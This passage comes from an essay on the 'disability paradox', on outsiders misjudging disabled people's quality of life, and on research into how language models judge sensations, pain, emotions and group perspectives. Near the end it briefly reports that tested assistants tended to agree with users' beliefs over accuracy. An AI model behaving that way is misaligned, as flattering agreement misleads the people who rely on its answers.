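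These beliefs matter most when doctors have to ration treatment. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some American states wrote rules for allocating ventilators and intensive-care beds that explicitly excluded people with disabilities. In March 2020 the federal office that enforces civil rights in health care warned that nobody should be denied treatment because of stereotypes or judgments about their quality of life. *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* describes a more ordinary danger. Professionals may judge a dying patient's quality of life without considering what gave that patient pleasure or purpose, and this brings them into conflict with the patient or the family.

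### Whether patients rate their lives too highly

The case against the outsiders assumes that the insiders are right, but the two groups may use the scale differently. Someone who has been ill for years may call an afternoon "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, but they report that in their other research the gap was larger on scales with clearly defined points, and remained on scales that people could not shift in this way. If patients were only using words differently, defining the words should have narrowed the gap.

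The kidney patients also estimated how happy they would be if they had never had the disease. Their average answer was 1.16, well above their measured mood of 0.70. Riis and colleagues conclude that the patients did not realise how well they had adapted, since healthy people's mood was only 0.83. But if the patients were using a shifted scale, 0.83 on the healthy scale might correspond to 1.16 on theirs, and they would be right that illness had made them less happy. Most of them had presumably been healthy once, and they rated both lives on one scale.

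If the patients were right, kidney disease had lowered their mood by about half a point. The healthy group had expected a drop of more than a point. Even on this reading, which favours the sceptic most, outsiders judged dialysis to be about twice as bad for mood as it was.

The other doubt is whether the patients' contentment, though real, shows how good their lives are. People often stop wanting what they cannot have, and philosophers call wishes that shrink to fit a person's situation adaptive preferences. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, found that adults with Down syndrome rated their lives more highly than people answering on their behalf did. The review suggests that their experience may have been too narrow for them to compare their lives with anything better. For example, a man who has always lived with his parents may say he is happy there because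 nobody has ever shown him a flat of his own.

This worry is serious when somebody has kept the alternatives from the person, and one way to check is to offer those alternatives and ask again. It is a much weaker general reason to distrust disabled people, partly because everyone's wishes adapt. Few people miss having a private orchestra, and nobody concludes that their contentment is an illusion. The Down syndrome review also suggests that caregivers may rate these lives low because they compare them with their own, and a caregiver's idea of a good life has adapted to her circumstances too.

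Lowered expectations also do not make all disabled people content, since nearly half of Albrecht and Devlieger's seriously disabled interviewees did not call their lives good. The worry about adaptive preferences is a reason to think that a good life takes more than a pleasant mood, and Riis and colleagues agree that people also value meaning, achievement and identity. But the healthy participants in the dialysis study were guessing at a mood, and that worry does not suggest they guessed correctly.

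People may also be answering a different question from the one outsiders have in mind. According to *A Matter of Taste?*, people with ALS who are asked about their quality of life report the good things they still experience. They do not weigh these against the bad things, as Albrecht and Devlieger supposed they did, or compare their lives with the time before the illness. They treat the paralysis as a fact of life, much as other people treat having to sleep. If so, a listener who hears "my life is good" can conclude that it contains things worth having, but not that nothing in it needs fixing.

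### Experiences that one cannot know beforehand

Perhaps the outsiders never had a chance. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it "teaches you something you could not have learned without having that kind of experience", in the words that *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* quotes from her. She develops David Lewis's claim that having an experience is the best way, and perhaps the only way, to learn what it is like. Someone deciding whether to have her first child, for example, may try to imagine life as a mother and ask whether she would like it. Paul argues that she cannot make the choice rationally in this way:

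1. To choose by asking what each life would be like for her, she has to know what each would be like.
2. Nobody can know what having a child is like before having one. Books and other parents' accounts do not supply this knowledge.
3. So she cannot put a value on that life by imagining it, and cannot use that value to choose.

The same reasoning would apply to a man who is considering an operation that may leave him paralysed.

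Amy Kind (2020), in *What Imagination Teaches*, disputes the second step. She accepts that experience is the best teacher, but thinks imagination "comes in a close second". She argues that skilled imaginers can sometimes use what she calls scaffolding to imagine experiences quite unlike any they have had. Someone who wants to know what it is like to use a wheelchair for life might start from her memory of a month on crutches, add the feeling of strangers staring at her on a foreign street, stretch the month to years and then take away the novelty. Imagining Hume's missing shade of blue takes only one small step of this kind, but Kind thinks a person can take many.

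It is hard to know whether scaffolding has helped someone imagine another life accurately. The healthy participants in the dialysis study had relevant experience to draw on, since everyone has been tired, bored and stuck in a chair for three hours, yet on average they imagined an unpleasant life where the patients had a pleasant one. Kind could fairly reply that they had no skill or training in imagining. In *Learning to Imagine* (2022), she discusses how people can become better at it. *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* similarly argues that Paul's strict definition overlooks the ways in which people can educate their imagination. But it is hard to improve a skill without seeing the results, and someone who imagines life in a wheelchair can find out how close she came only by asking a person who lives it.

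Paul's argument also cannot explain why the healthy group's guesses were far too low on average. If these people had merely lacked information about dialysis, they should have guessed too high about as often as too low. They had a mistaken picture of dialysis, and people can correct a mistaken picture of how others feel without having the experience themselves. A healthy woman who reads that dialysis patients are in a fairly good mood most of the time still does not know what dialysis is like, but she knows enough not to refuse it out of dread.

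### Imagining and asking

The usual advice for understanding another person is to put oneself in their place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, asked 336 people whether this would make judgements more accurate on various tests, and about two-thirds thought it would. They then ran 24 experiments comparing participants told to imagine being the other person with participants who had no such instructions or could use any method they liked.

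In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. They named the emotion in a face or a posture, told real smiles from fake ones, or decided whether someone was lying. Those who imagined being the other person took longer and reported trying harder to take that person's perspective, but they were slightly less accurate (*d* = −0.26). In the other nine, participants mostly predicted what a partner or a new acquaintance would think of films, jokes, works of art or everyday activities. Imagining being the other person made the predictions slightly worse on one measure of accuracy and made no detectable difference on two others.

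Imagining did make people less self-centred on a task that required them to set aside something they knew but a character in a story did not. Eyal and colleagues argue that being less self-centred improves accuracy only if the two people really differ and the imaginer replaces her own view with a better one. They cite a study of married couples who would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if each had assumed that the other agreed, since couples tend to agree.

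The last experiment compared imagining with asking. One member of each of 104 couples predicted, on a seven-point scale, how the other would respond to 20 statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some spent five minutes beforehand writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. Partners answered in conversation rather than with numbers, so the predictors still had to translate each answer into a point on the scale.

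| What the predictor did first | Correct out of 20 | How many they thought were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Used any method they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about every statement | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed. People who asked about half of them did no better than the control group on the other half. The couples had been together for ten years on average, which added only about two correct answers to the roughly three expected from guessing.

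Hearing people's answers unsurprisingly made it easier to predict them. The more useful finding is that participants did not notice how much it helped. The groups' estimates of the number they got correct did not differ reliably, so those who had spent five minutes imagining thought they had done about as well as those who had asked.

None of these experiments concerned disability, and a five-minute instruction is not the trained imagination Kind has in mind. But the healthy participants in the dialysis study were also told to imagine being someone else, and their guesses were far too low. Both studies fit the inference account, since imagining gives people no new information about the other person.

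### What testimony can and cannot repair

Testimony is best at correcting estimates. A woman with a bowel disease may put off a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel into a bag outside the body, because she expects to be miserable afterwards. People who have had one can tell her how their mood changed over the first year and which problems faded or lasted. They can also tell her things she would not have thought of, such as which clothes to avoid. She should ask several of them, because one person's account may be unusual, and ask about specifics such as sleep, travel and sex, because a general question may bring only the good news.

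If Paul is right, she still will not know what living with a colostomy is like. She cannot be sure that she will react as most people do, even if Kind were right and she could imagine perfectly what that life is like for someone else. Former patients can also be wrong about parts of their own story. The dialysis patients were accurate about their present lives, but if Riis and colleagues are right, they misjudged how much happier they would have been without the illness. People who have come through a hardship tend to remember it as easier than it was.

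Testimony is hard to get from some people, including many with severe brain injuries. The dialysis study left out 45 of the clinics' 299 patients because they were blind, deaf or illiterate, did not speak English, or had dementia. The less people can say, the more outsiders have to judge for them, and outsiders tend to rate their lives too low. But *A Matter of Taste?* lists being unable to communicate among the obstacles to a good life, so the people who are missing may be worse off than those who answered, and outsiders can't simply assume that both groups feel the same.

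Testimony also fails to inform a listener who discounts it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a paralysed patient has a good life, and the patient says that she does. If the doctor believes that 90% of patients with good lives would say this and only 20% of those with bad lives would, the doctor's estimate should rise to 53%. But if the doctor believes that 80% of patients with bad lives would also say it, out of pride or to avoid seeming ungrateful, the estimate should rise only to 22%. The doctor would probably have believed the patient at once if she had said that her life was bad.

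The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credit than she deserves. Some doubt is fair, because people do sometimes claim to be happier than they are. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* notes that people answer differently when they know that researchers are surveying them as patients. But a listener needs evidence for how far to discount what someone says, and the dialysis study counts against discounting patients' reports heavily. The patients recalled an average mood of 0.70 for the week, which exactly matched the average they had reported when beeped, while the healthy participants misremembered theirs.

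The phrase "disability paradox" implies that outsiders' expectations are normal and that disabled people's reports need explaining. Iezzoni and colleagues call the concept somewhat outdated for this reason. They also think it ethically unacceptable for disabled patients to have to prove to their doctors that their lives are good in order to get equal treatment, since other patients never have to. A doctor still has to ask what a patient values to know which treatment would suit her, but whether she gets a ventilator should not depend on how convincingly she answers. And when a man with a spinal cord injury says that he can feel the scalpel in his leg, the doctor does not need a theory of his quality of life, or an injury of her own, to give him anaesthetic.

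## What language models get right about states and lives they know from text

The healthy people who imagined life on dialysis had bodies much like the patients' but little information about them. Language models, as far as anyone knows, have never been tired, hurt or bored, but they learn from a vast amount of writing, some of it by people describing their own pain, blindness or divorce. Researchers can ask a model many of the questions they ask people, such as how alike two colours are or how badly a patient is hurting. The answers are mostly evidence of how well the model recognises, estimates and explains states. They cannot show whether it knows what a state is like, because it could have learned the right words from people who do.

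### Colours, sounds and tastes

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) starts from a thought experiment. An expedition reaches a deserted planet, finds only a huge archive of text, and tries to work out how the world looked and sounded to the inhabitants. The researchers put three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the expedition's position, with human text as the archive. They described two stimuli to a model, for example by giving the computer codes for two colours, and asked it to rate how similar they were. They then compared the average of ten such ratings with the judgments of people who had seen, heard or tasted the stimuli.

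| Sense | What people compared | Best correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | 8 tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | 16 recorded speech sounds | 0.57 (GPT-4) |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt, sugar and quinine | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) |

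The correlations are highest for stimuli that can be described by numbers. A tone has a frequency, and a colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light, so a model could match human ratings fairly well by treating close numbers as similar. But people also hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than two notes slightly closer together, and the models' similarity ratings also rose at exactly the octave. A person could learn about this effect by reading about music, without ever hearing it.

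When the researchers split their listeners into two groups, the groups' judgments of consonants agreed at only 0.46, so GPT-4 predicted people's judgments about as well as other people did. The pitch and consonant data were new, so the models could not have read them in training, though they might have read the other four sets.

GPT-4 did less well at naming colours. It chose one of 15 names for each of 330 colours, in English and in Russian, which has separate words for light and dark blue. It separated the two blues much as Russian speakers do. But in English it called 46 of the colours turquoise, a name people chose most often for only 15. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4 scored 0.59 against English speakers, compared with 0.73 for an independent group of people.

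These results show the ability to explain and predict, because the models predicted what people would say about their sensations. Many adults blind from birth do something similar when they place orange between red and yellow, but they have to rely on words, whereas the models had color codes that contain most of the answer.

### Ratings of words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by thousands of people from two existing surveys. One set of questions asked about things other than the body, such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is or how easy it is to picture. A second set asked how much people experience the thing through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body. A third asked how much they experience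 it through actions of the legs, hands, mouth, torso or head.

The models were closest to people on the first kind of question and furthest from them on movement. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports a correlation of over 0.90 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's for how good or bad a word's meaning is, but only 0.38 for the foot and leg. GPT-4's correlation for the foot and leg was 0.58.

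The researchers also tested whether a model resembled individual people less than those people resembled one another. They found no evidence of this in 16 of 28 comparisons on questions that did not ask about the body, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement. All six of the comparisons on the senses and movement involved GPT-4. It matched people on touch, sight, taste and sensations inside the body, but not on hearing or smell.

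Agreeing with individual people as well as they agree with each other is an easy standard for a model to meet. Suppose that each person's ratings correlate with the group average at 0.7 and that people's departures from the average are unrelated. Two people's ratings will then correlate at about 0.49, while a model that correlates with the average at 0.9 will correlate with each person's ratings at about 0.63. Most models still fell short of this standard on ratings of the senses and movement.

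Xu and colleagues suggest that models may do poorly on movement either because people seldom describe movements in words or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body. A study by Wu and others, described in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, favours the first explanation. Further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' ratings. Such training gives a model more of people's answers but no body, so much of what the models lacked was probably information.

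GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the questions most closely related to vision, and how closely a question related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in that advantage. For Gemini over PaLM, it accounted for 26%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that images helped. But Marjieh and colleagues had found that GPT-4 improved on colour by about as much as on pitch and taste, and the two GPT models also differed in other ways. GPT-4 also had far more room to improve on how easy a word is to picture, where GPT-3.5 had scored only 0.26, than on how good or bad a word's meaning is.

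The comparison with people blind from birth best fits text-only models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM. Developers now train their leading models on images too. A model whose training included many pictures of hippos can learn from them how hippo skin looks, rather than inferring from "mammal" that hippos are furry. Pictures do not give the same help with pain, because a photograph of a broken ankle shows the injury but not how much it hurt.

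Larger models generally do better on questions about the senses. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models' ratings were closer to people's than smaller models' ratings were, but even the best models differed from people more than people differed from one another. GPT-4's ratings were also closer to people's than those of GPT-4o, a later model.

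### What models mention without being asked

A model may be able to connect a word with fear and still not mention fear when listing what it associates with the word. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested this on 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model was asked to list four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", for example, a person might mention a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. Another model sorted the answers into sensation and movement, internal states and emotions, social matters, and verbal associations. Human coders who re-sorted some of the answers got nearly the same results.

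Compared with people, the models mentioned far fewer emotions and internal states and far more verbal associations. The researchers measured how well each model's mix of categories for a word matched people's mix for the same word. The best correlation was 0.37, compared with an estimated correlation of about 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

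Part of this gap may come from the comparison itself. The words in the first experiment were originally German, and the models received English translations. The human figures also compare group averages, so one person's list would fall short of them too. But the models resembled one another more than they resembled people, which suggests that their answers share a pattern and are not just noisy.

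The same models did much better when the question named the dimension. The researchers asked them to rate how strongly they associated each of 751 nouns with 14 dimensions, including emotion, morality, colour and taste. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better on this task. Two of Google's small Gemma models came fairly close to people on most dimensions but fell far short on the senses. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that models match people less well on the senses than on questions that do not ask about the body.

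Both tasks concern *explaining*, because they test which feelings and sensations go with an idea. A model with this pattern is like a doctor who answers well when a patient asks whether other people find the treatment frightening, but would not have raised the subject. Someone who asks such a model about early retirement may hear a lot about pensions before anything about loneliness. But the experiments used single words, so they do not show how often this happens in conversation.

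Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside the two Gemma models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many separate features, to look for features that became more active for words that people relate to emotion, movement and so on. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. Some features tracked those ratings more closely than the model's own answers did. When the researchers turned up a feature related to internal states, the model mentioned more internal states. They also cite Sofroniew and others (2026), who found internal directions that correspond to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

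These findings are evidence that models hold information about emotions in a form that affects what they write, but not that models feel anything. If a response in the insula does not show that people born without pain know what pain is like, a feature that responds to words about grief is even weaker evidence that a model knows what grief is like.

### Pain in written cases

Doctors and nurses often misjudge pain in systematic ways. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews evidence that American patients from ethnic minorities receive less pain treatment than White patients. In one study, half of the White medical students and junior doctors held mistaken beliefs about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. A model that learned medicine from text written in such a system could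 have learned its errors too, and early models apparently did. GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different treatment depending on a patient's race and gender. But when another group gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real hospital cases and changed only the patient's race and sex, the changes made no difference to either model's pain ratings or opioid prescriptions.

Young and Matthews tested 17 models. Some were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and others were among the smaller, cheaper models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model read a case, rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10, and decided on a painkiller or an opioid dose. The researchers then repeated the case, changing only the patient's identity, using four races and two sexes. Some versions stated the race and sex. Others gave only a name, such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington, in case a stated race made the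 models unusually careful.

In a pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10, which anchored the models' answers. The researchers therefore replaced the rating with descriptions of behaviour. A man with a kidney stone, for example, was "Pacing the room, unable to sit still, grimacing", with a fast pulse.

It is reasonable for a model to stick to the patient's own pain rating, although its answer then doesn't show whether it can estimate pain. A nurse should do the same when an autistic woman says "nine" in a flat voice. The behavioural version does test *estimating*, but it requires hardly any *recognising*, because whoever wrote "grimacing" had already read the patient's face. It also favours patients who show pain in the usual way. If a woman with the same kidney stone sat still and spoke calmly, the model would have much less evidence of her pain.

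Patients' identity barely affected the pain ratings. In the larger of the two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings showed a difference reliably smaller than a quarter of a point. Using names instead of explicit labels to indicate identity revealed no hidden bias. A few differences within individual models remained significant, and they favoured Black patients.

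The evidence on opioids is weaker. The smaller study, with four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between groups. It could therefore have missed a gap the size of the one Young and Matthews cite, from an emergency department where 56% of men but only 45% of women in similar pain received an opioid.

Models that treat everyone alike may still estimate pain badly. The cases were fictional, so nobody could say how much pain any patient was in, and a model that answered "8" to every case would have shown no bias. Some models do seem to have been wrong. The clinician who wrote the 50 cases recommended the lower opioid dose in every one, but the White male patient got the higher dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. The models differed from one another far more than any one model's answers differed between patients,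 so the choice of model would matter more to a patient than his race.

Repeating a request can also produce differences that look like bias. Young and Matthews cite an audit of an AI agent for clinical work that chose a different action in 8.7% of cases when the researchers ran the same request again. For caution about controlled drugs, the figure was 17.9%. So if changing a patient from a man to a woman reverses 15% of a model's opioid decisions, the change of sex may have had no effect. Young and Matthews therefore measured how often each model gave different answers to the same request.

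Models have done worse on other medical decisions. In an earlier study of emergency triage by the same two researchers, changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Another audit, which compared decisions with patients' later outcomes, found harmful changes in priority when the notes mentioned psychiatric illness, homelessness or drug use, but not when they mentioned race, language or insurance. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not about homelessness. Or the models may be reproducing a habit of doctors, who often take complaints less seriously from patients who are mentally ill, homeless or use drugs.

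### Emotions and the words of sympathy

Models now often outscore people on tests of emotional understanding. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), large models consistently outscored people, including psychology students, on standard tests of cognitive empathy, which cover recognising and explaining emotions. But all the models scored lower than people on affective empathy, or sharing what someone else feels.

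Both results are hard to interpret. Standard tests have often been in print for years, so a model may have been trained on the questions or discussions of them. Tests of whether a model shares a feeling can rely only on its words, so a low score may just mean that its developers trained it not to claim feelings.

Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025), in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, argue that such tests should cover AI systems' ability to sense emotional cues, explain emotions, respond suitably and adapt to the person. They leave out feeling because they see no reason to think AI systems have any. They also think a text-only test measures a narrower skill, since people also show emotion through their faces, voices and timing. A system trained mainly on data from the majority may be good at reading most people but bad at reading autistic people, for example.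 An average score would hide this, just as the old triangle test hid the mistakes of non-autistic people.

The best test would be the one Cheang and Rum used for people, in which the storyteller's own ratings are the standard. Much of the research on models and empathy uses other people's opinions instead. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Groh, 2025) compared how models, experts and paid online workers assessed 200 real conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. It reports that models could identify both fitting and unfitting replies. This shows that models can recognise a supportive reply, but not that they can tell how the person with the problem felt after reading it.

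Models are also good at writing such replies. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, note that people who do not know who wrote a reply often judge a model's to be more empathic than a human's. In their study, a model described realistic troubles at work or in private life, and 968 people tried to comfort it over 2,904 conversations. Participants reported feeling empathy but regularly failed to express it. Personal feedback from a model made them clearly better at expressing it.

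If people can feel sympathy without showing it, the wording of a reply is poor evidence of concern, whether the reply comes from a person or a model. A friend who writes "that's rough, want me to come over?" may be a better friend than the wording suggests. The feedback also improved the participants' replies within a single experiment, which suggests that much of what readers reward is technique. A model trained on many comforting letters has had plenty of chances to learn it.

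### Speaking as a member of a group

Some companies and researchers now use models in place of people in surveys and product tests, telling the model to answer as, say, a woman or a blind person. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested how well four models from 2023, including GPT-4, take on such perspectives. They told each model to speak from the perspective of one of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability, then asked what it is like to belong to that group in America today, or what the speaker thought about a political subject such as immigration.

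Some of the 3,200 human participants were members of the group and spoke for themselves, and others were outsiders who described or imitated the group. For each group, the researchers collected 100 answers from each source and measured whether the model's answers were closer to the insiders' or the outsiders'. They used six measures, some based on wording and some on meaning. One compared how hard each answer made life in the group seem, so the task involved some *estimating* as well as *explaining and predicting*.

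For several groups, the models sounded more like outsiders than like members of the group. When the question was what it is like to be a person with impaired vision, the model was reliably closer to the outsiders in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The count was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. On political questions, the models again sounded like outsiders when they answered as people with impaired vision, non-binary people, women, or young adults. For some other groups there was no such pattern. When the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, the groups' answers hardly differed, so there was little difference for the models to miss.

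The 24 comparisons are not independent, since the six measures score the same answers, but the examples help explain the results. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". People with impaired vision mostly talk about other things when asked about immigration. GPT-4's answer resembles the focusing illusion, which may be one reason healthy people underestimated the mood of dialysis patients. The instruction is probably part of the cause, because a sighted person asked to speak as a blind person would also have blindness on her mind, and the insiders had no such prompt.

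Wang and colleagues think the main cause is the training text. Authors seldom say who they are, so when a text mentions a blind person, a sighted writer may well have written it. The model then learns what outsiders say about a group along with what its members say, and nothing marks which is which. This would also explain the result for White people, who rarely mention their own race, so much of the writing that does mention it comes from others.

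The effect of changing the prompt supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced the label "Black man" with a name common among Black men, such as Darnell Pierre, the answers moved closer to what Black participants had written, though not all the way and not in every model. Writing often carries its author's name, so a name in the prompt may lead the model to text by members of the group. The change helped less with White names, and it can't be used for blindness because names don't reveal whether someone is blind.

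Newer models trained in a similar way would probably have the same fault, and Wang and colleagues expect it to persist. They make no claim about models trained differently, for example on text that records who wrote it. Their results are three years old, which is a long time for this technology. Repeating the test on current models would be simple, and it would be more useful to add groups that doctors and carers often have to judge, such as people with paralysis or chronic pain.

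The models also gave less varied answers than people did. When the answers were sorted into five categories, 100 attempts by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 usually covered only three. The models' answers in the voice of a non-binary person often included the complaint that others ignored their pronouns. The human participants disagreed about pronouns, and one used both "he" and "they". Someone relying on the models would learn of a common complaint but miss this disagreement. Wang and colleagues tried to get more varied answers from GPT-4 by raising its randomness setting, but the answers had become nonsense by the time their wording was as varied as people's.

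## How far the human cases carry over to AI

A defender of a language model's judgement of pain can point to Danziger's patients, who had never felt an injury either. The most empathic of them still estimated other people's pain correctly. The comparison works much better as a counterexample than as an analogy.

A single patient who can estimate pain without ever having felt anything like it refutes the claim that nobody can estimate a state without having had one of the same kind. The patient doesn't have to resemble a chatbot, because the claim covers everyone. This removes one argument that chatbots cannot estimate pain, but it doesn't show that they can, since they may be unable to for some other reason.

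Used as an analogy, the comparison is meant to show that a language model *can* understand, and then the resemblance matters a great deal. The argument would run roughly like this:

1. People who have never had a state can recognise it in others, estimate it and explain it.
2. They do this with what they have learned from other people's words and behaviour.
3. A language model has learned from far more words than any one person could hear.
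4. The people had nothing else that their success depended on and that the model lacks.
5. Therefore a language model can recognise, estimate and explain states it has never had.

The human evidence supports premise 1, with exceptions such as the filmed accidents and the colours of animals. It supports premise 2 fairly well, since blind people who think hippos have fur presumably inferred this from what others told them about mammals. Premise 3 is true of words, although the people had also watched faces and heard groans all their lives. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which nobody has tested, because no experiment can take away a person's other feelings, body and upbringing to see how well she would manage without them.

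Researchers can also test a model directly by comparing its answers with people's own reports. Where such a test exists, it is better evidence than any analogy with patients. The analogy is mainly useful for situations that nobody has tested and for guessing which mistakes to look for.

### What the people had besides testimony

The people in these cases lacked one kind of state but could reason from others, such as fear, grief or hearing. If a language model has no felt states at all, it has to learn everything about them from text, including that a bad state can push everything else out of someone's mind.

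The people in these cases also had human bodies. A man who feels no pain still learns that he cannot open a jar with a broken wrist, that the wrist swells and that it takes weeks to heal. Text describes all of this, and pictures and video can add more, so the gap between these people and an AI may be one of degree. But people seldom write down what their readers already know from having a body.

The most important difference may be in how people and AI models are corrected. If a girl who cannot feel pain laughs at her brother's burnt hand, he will tell her she is wrong, and he knows because he feels the pain. Chat assistants are corrected differently, as Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, human raters compare its possible replies, and developers use a second model, trained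 on those comparisons, to push it towards the replies that people prefer. Fabes and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, in which all five assistants tested tended to agree with what the user seemed to believe. The raters sometimes preferred a well-written reply that confirmed a belief to an accurate one. A rater who likes a reply about a burnt hand usually doesn't have a burnt hand, so her approval is a much weaker check than the brother's correction.

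An ordinary conversation does not teach the model anything lasting either. Fabes and colleagues explain that its weights, the learned numbers that turn input into output, stay the same whoever it talks to. A companion app may store notes about a user and add them to the model's input as text. Researchers have begun to update a model's weights from its own conversations, but this damages other things the model had learned. So a nurse who underrates a patient's pain may judge everyone's pain a little better the next day, while a model makes the same mistake with the next patient unless its developers retrain it.

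The model does have much more testimony. Thousands of patients have written more about kidney stones than any parent could tell a child, and a model can draw on all of it at once. This should help most with common conditions, and less with new or unusual ones or with people who write little about themselves. Danziger's patients had trouble in those situations too.

### A system that may feel nothing at all

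None of the human cases can test Véliz's claim that one must have felt *something*, because everyone in them has.

Fabes and colleagues cite a 2005 review by Blair, which found that people with psychopathic traits respond weakly to others' distress but can still work out what others think and feel. They write that a language model, unlike a person with blunted emotional machinery, is a system "in which no such machinery exists". They conclude only that researchers can study what an AI produces separately from what it feels, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

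Their claim that the machinery does not exist is less secure. It rests on a description of the model as predicting a piece of a word at a time, giving more weight to some earlier words than to others, and keeping no inner state once the reply is finished. This shows that the model has no hormones or nerve endings, but not that it has no states of any kind, because a description of nerve cells firing would not mention feelings either. If nothing persists between replies, that shows at most that a state could not outlast a reply. There is no strong evidence that language models feel anything, and no proof that they do not, so it is worth asking what would follow in each case.

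Suppose AI models feel nothing. If one could still estimate pain well, even in situations nobody had described to it, then estimating pain would not require feeling. Véliz could still deny that the model understands what it means to hurt someone.

Such a model might even have an advantage. The volunteers who had taken a dummy painkiller underrated another person's pain because their own pain had faded, and a system without pain cannot make that mistake. Fabes and colleagues add that an AI companion does not get tired or uncomfortable and does not need to be understood in return. They think its empathic replies are "unusually well calibrated in part because nothing is being felt". However, the findings they cite are about how warmly readers receive the replies, and a reply can comfort someone while badly misjudging her pain. A model's tendency to agree with the user could also distort its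 estimate as much as tiredness distorts a person's.

If models do have states, they might meet Véliz's requirement, but they would not necessarily judge people better. A state that arises while a system predicts text need not be anything like pain, and Nagel thought that grasping another's experience requires a similar point of view. A model that judged a patient by its own states could make the same kind of mistake as someone born without pain who judges a gymnast's fall by how it would feel to him. Its states would help only if they resembled human ones closely enough. Whether or not models have states, one would have to check their estimates against what patients report. Whether they have states matters more for whether they could know what pain is like, and for what people might owe them.

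### Robots with needs of their own

If feelings are what AI lacks, engineers could try to build them. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Yalçin (2026) review work on robots and animated characters that respond to people's emotions, and ask what it would take for a robot to *be* sorry and not just look sorry. They take up the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's view that feelings express how well or badly things are going in a body and mind. A newborn, for example, cries when she is hungry or cold. A robot's nearest equivalents to hunger and cold would be a low battery and overheating motors.

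A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, but hardly anyone thinks it feels hungry. Lim and Yalçin therefore describe two additions. One is an artificial insula, a central hub that receives every signal about the robot's condition and marks it as good or bad. The other is an upbringing. In experiments by Cynthia Breazeal's group, a robot called Leonardo learned, partly from the way people spoke to it, that Cookie Monster was bad and Big Bird was good. In 2015, Lim and a colleague built a simple robot with an artificial insula, bodily states, and human caregivers who praised, scolded and comforted it. Lim and Yalçin present this as an answer to the question "How could you understand how I feel if you've never felt it yourself?"

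The upbringing would provide some of the correction that language models lack. The artificial insula is less convincing, because the insula also responded when Danziger's patients saw injuries, although they had never felt the pain of one. A signal is therefore not painful just because it passes through such a hub. It is also unclear whether a low battery would help a robot understand the pain of a broken wrist. Hume's missing shade of blue lies between shades that the observer has seen, but hunger and the pain of a broken wrist hardly lie on one scale.

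To test whether the needs add anything, one could train two robots on the same text, raise only one of them with bodily states, and compare both robots' estimates of people's pain with those people's own ratings. Lim and Yalçin report no such experiment.

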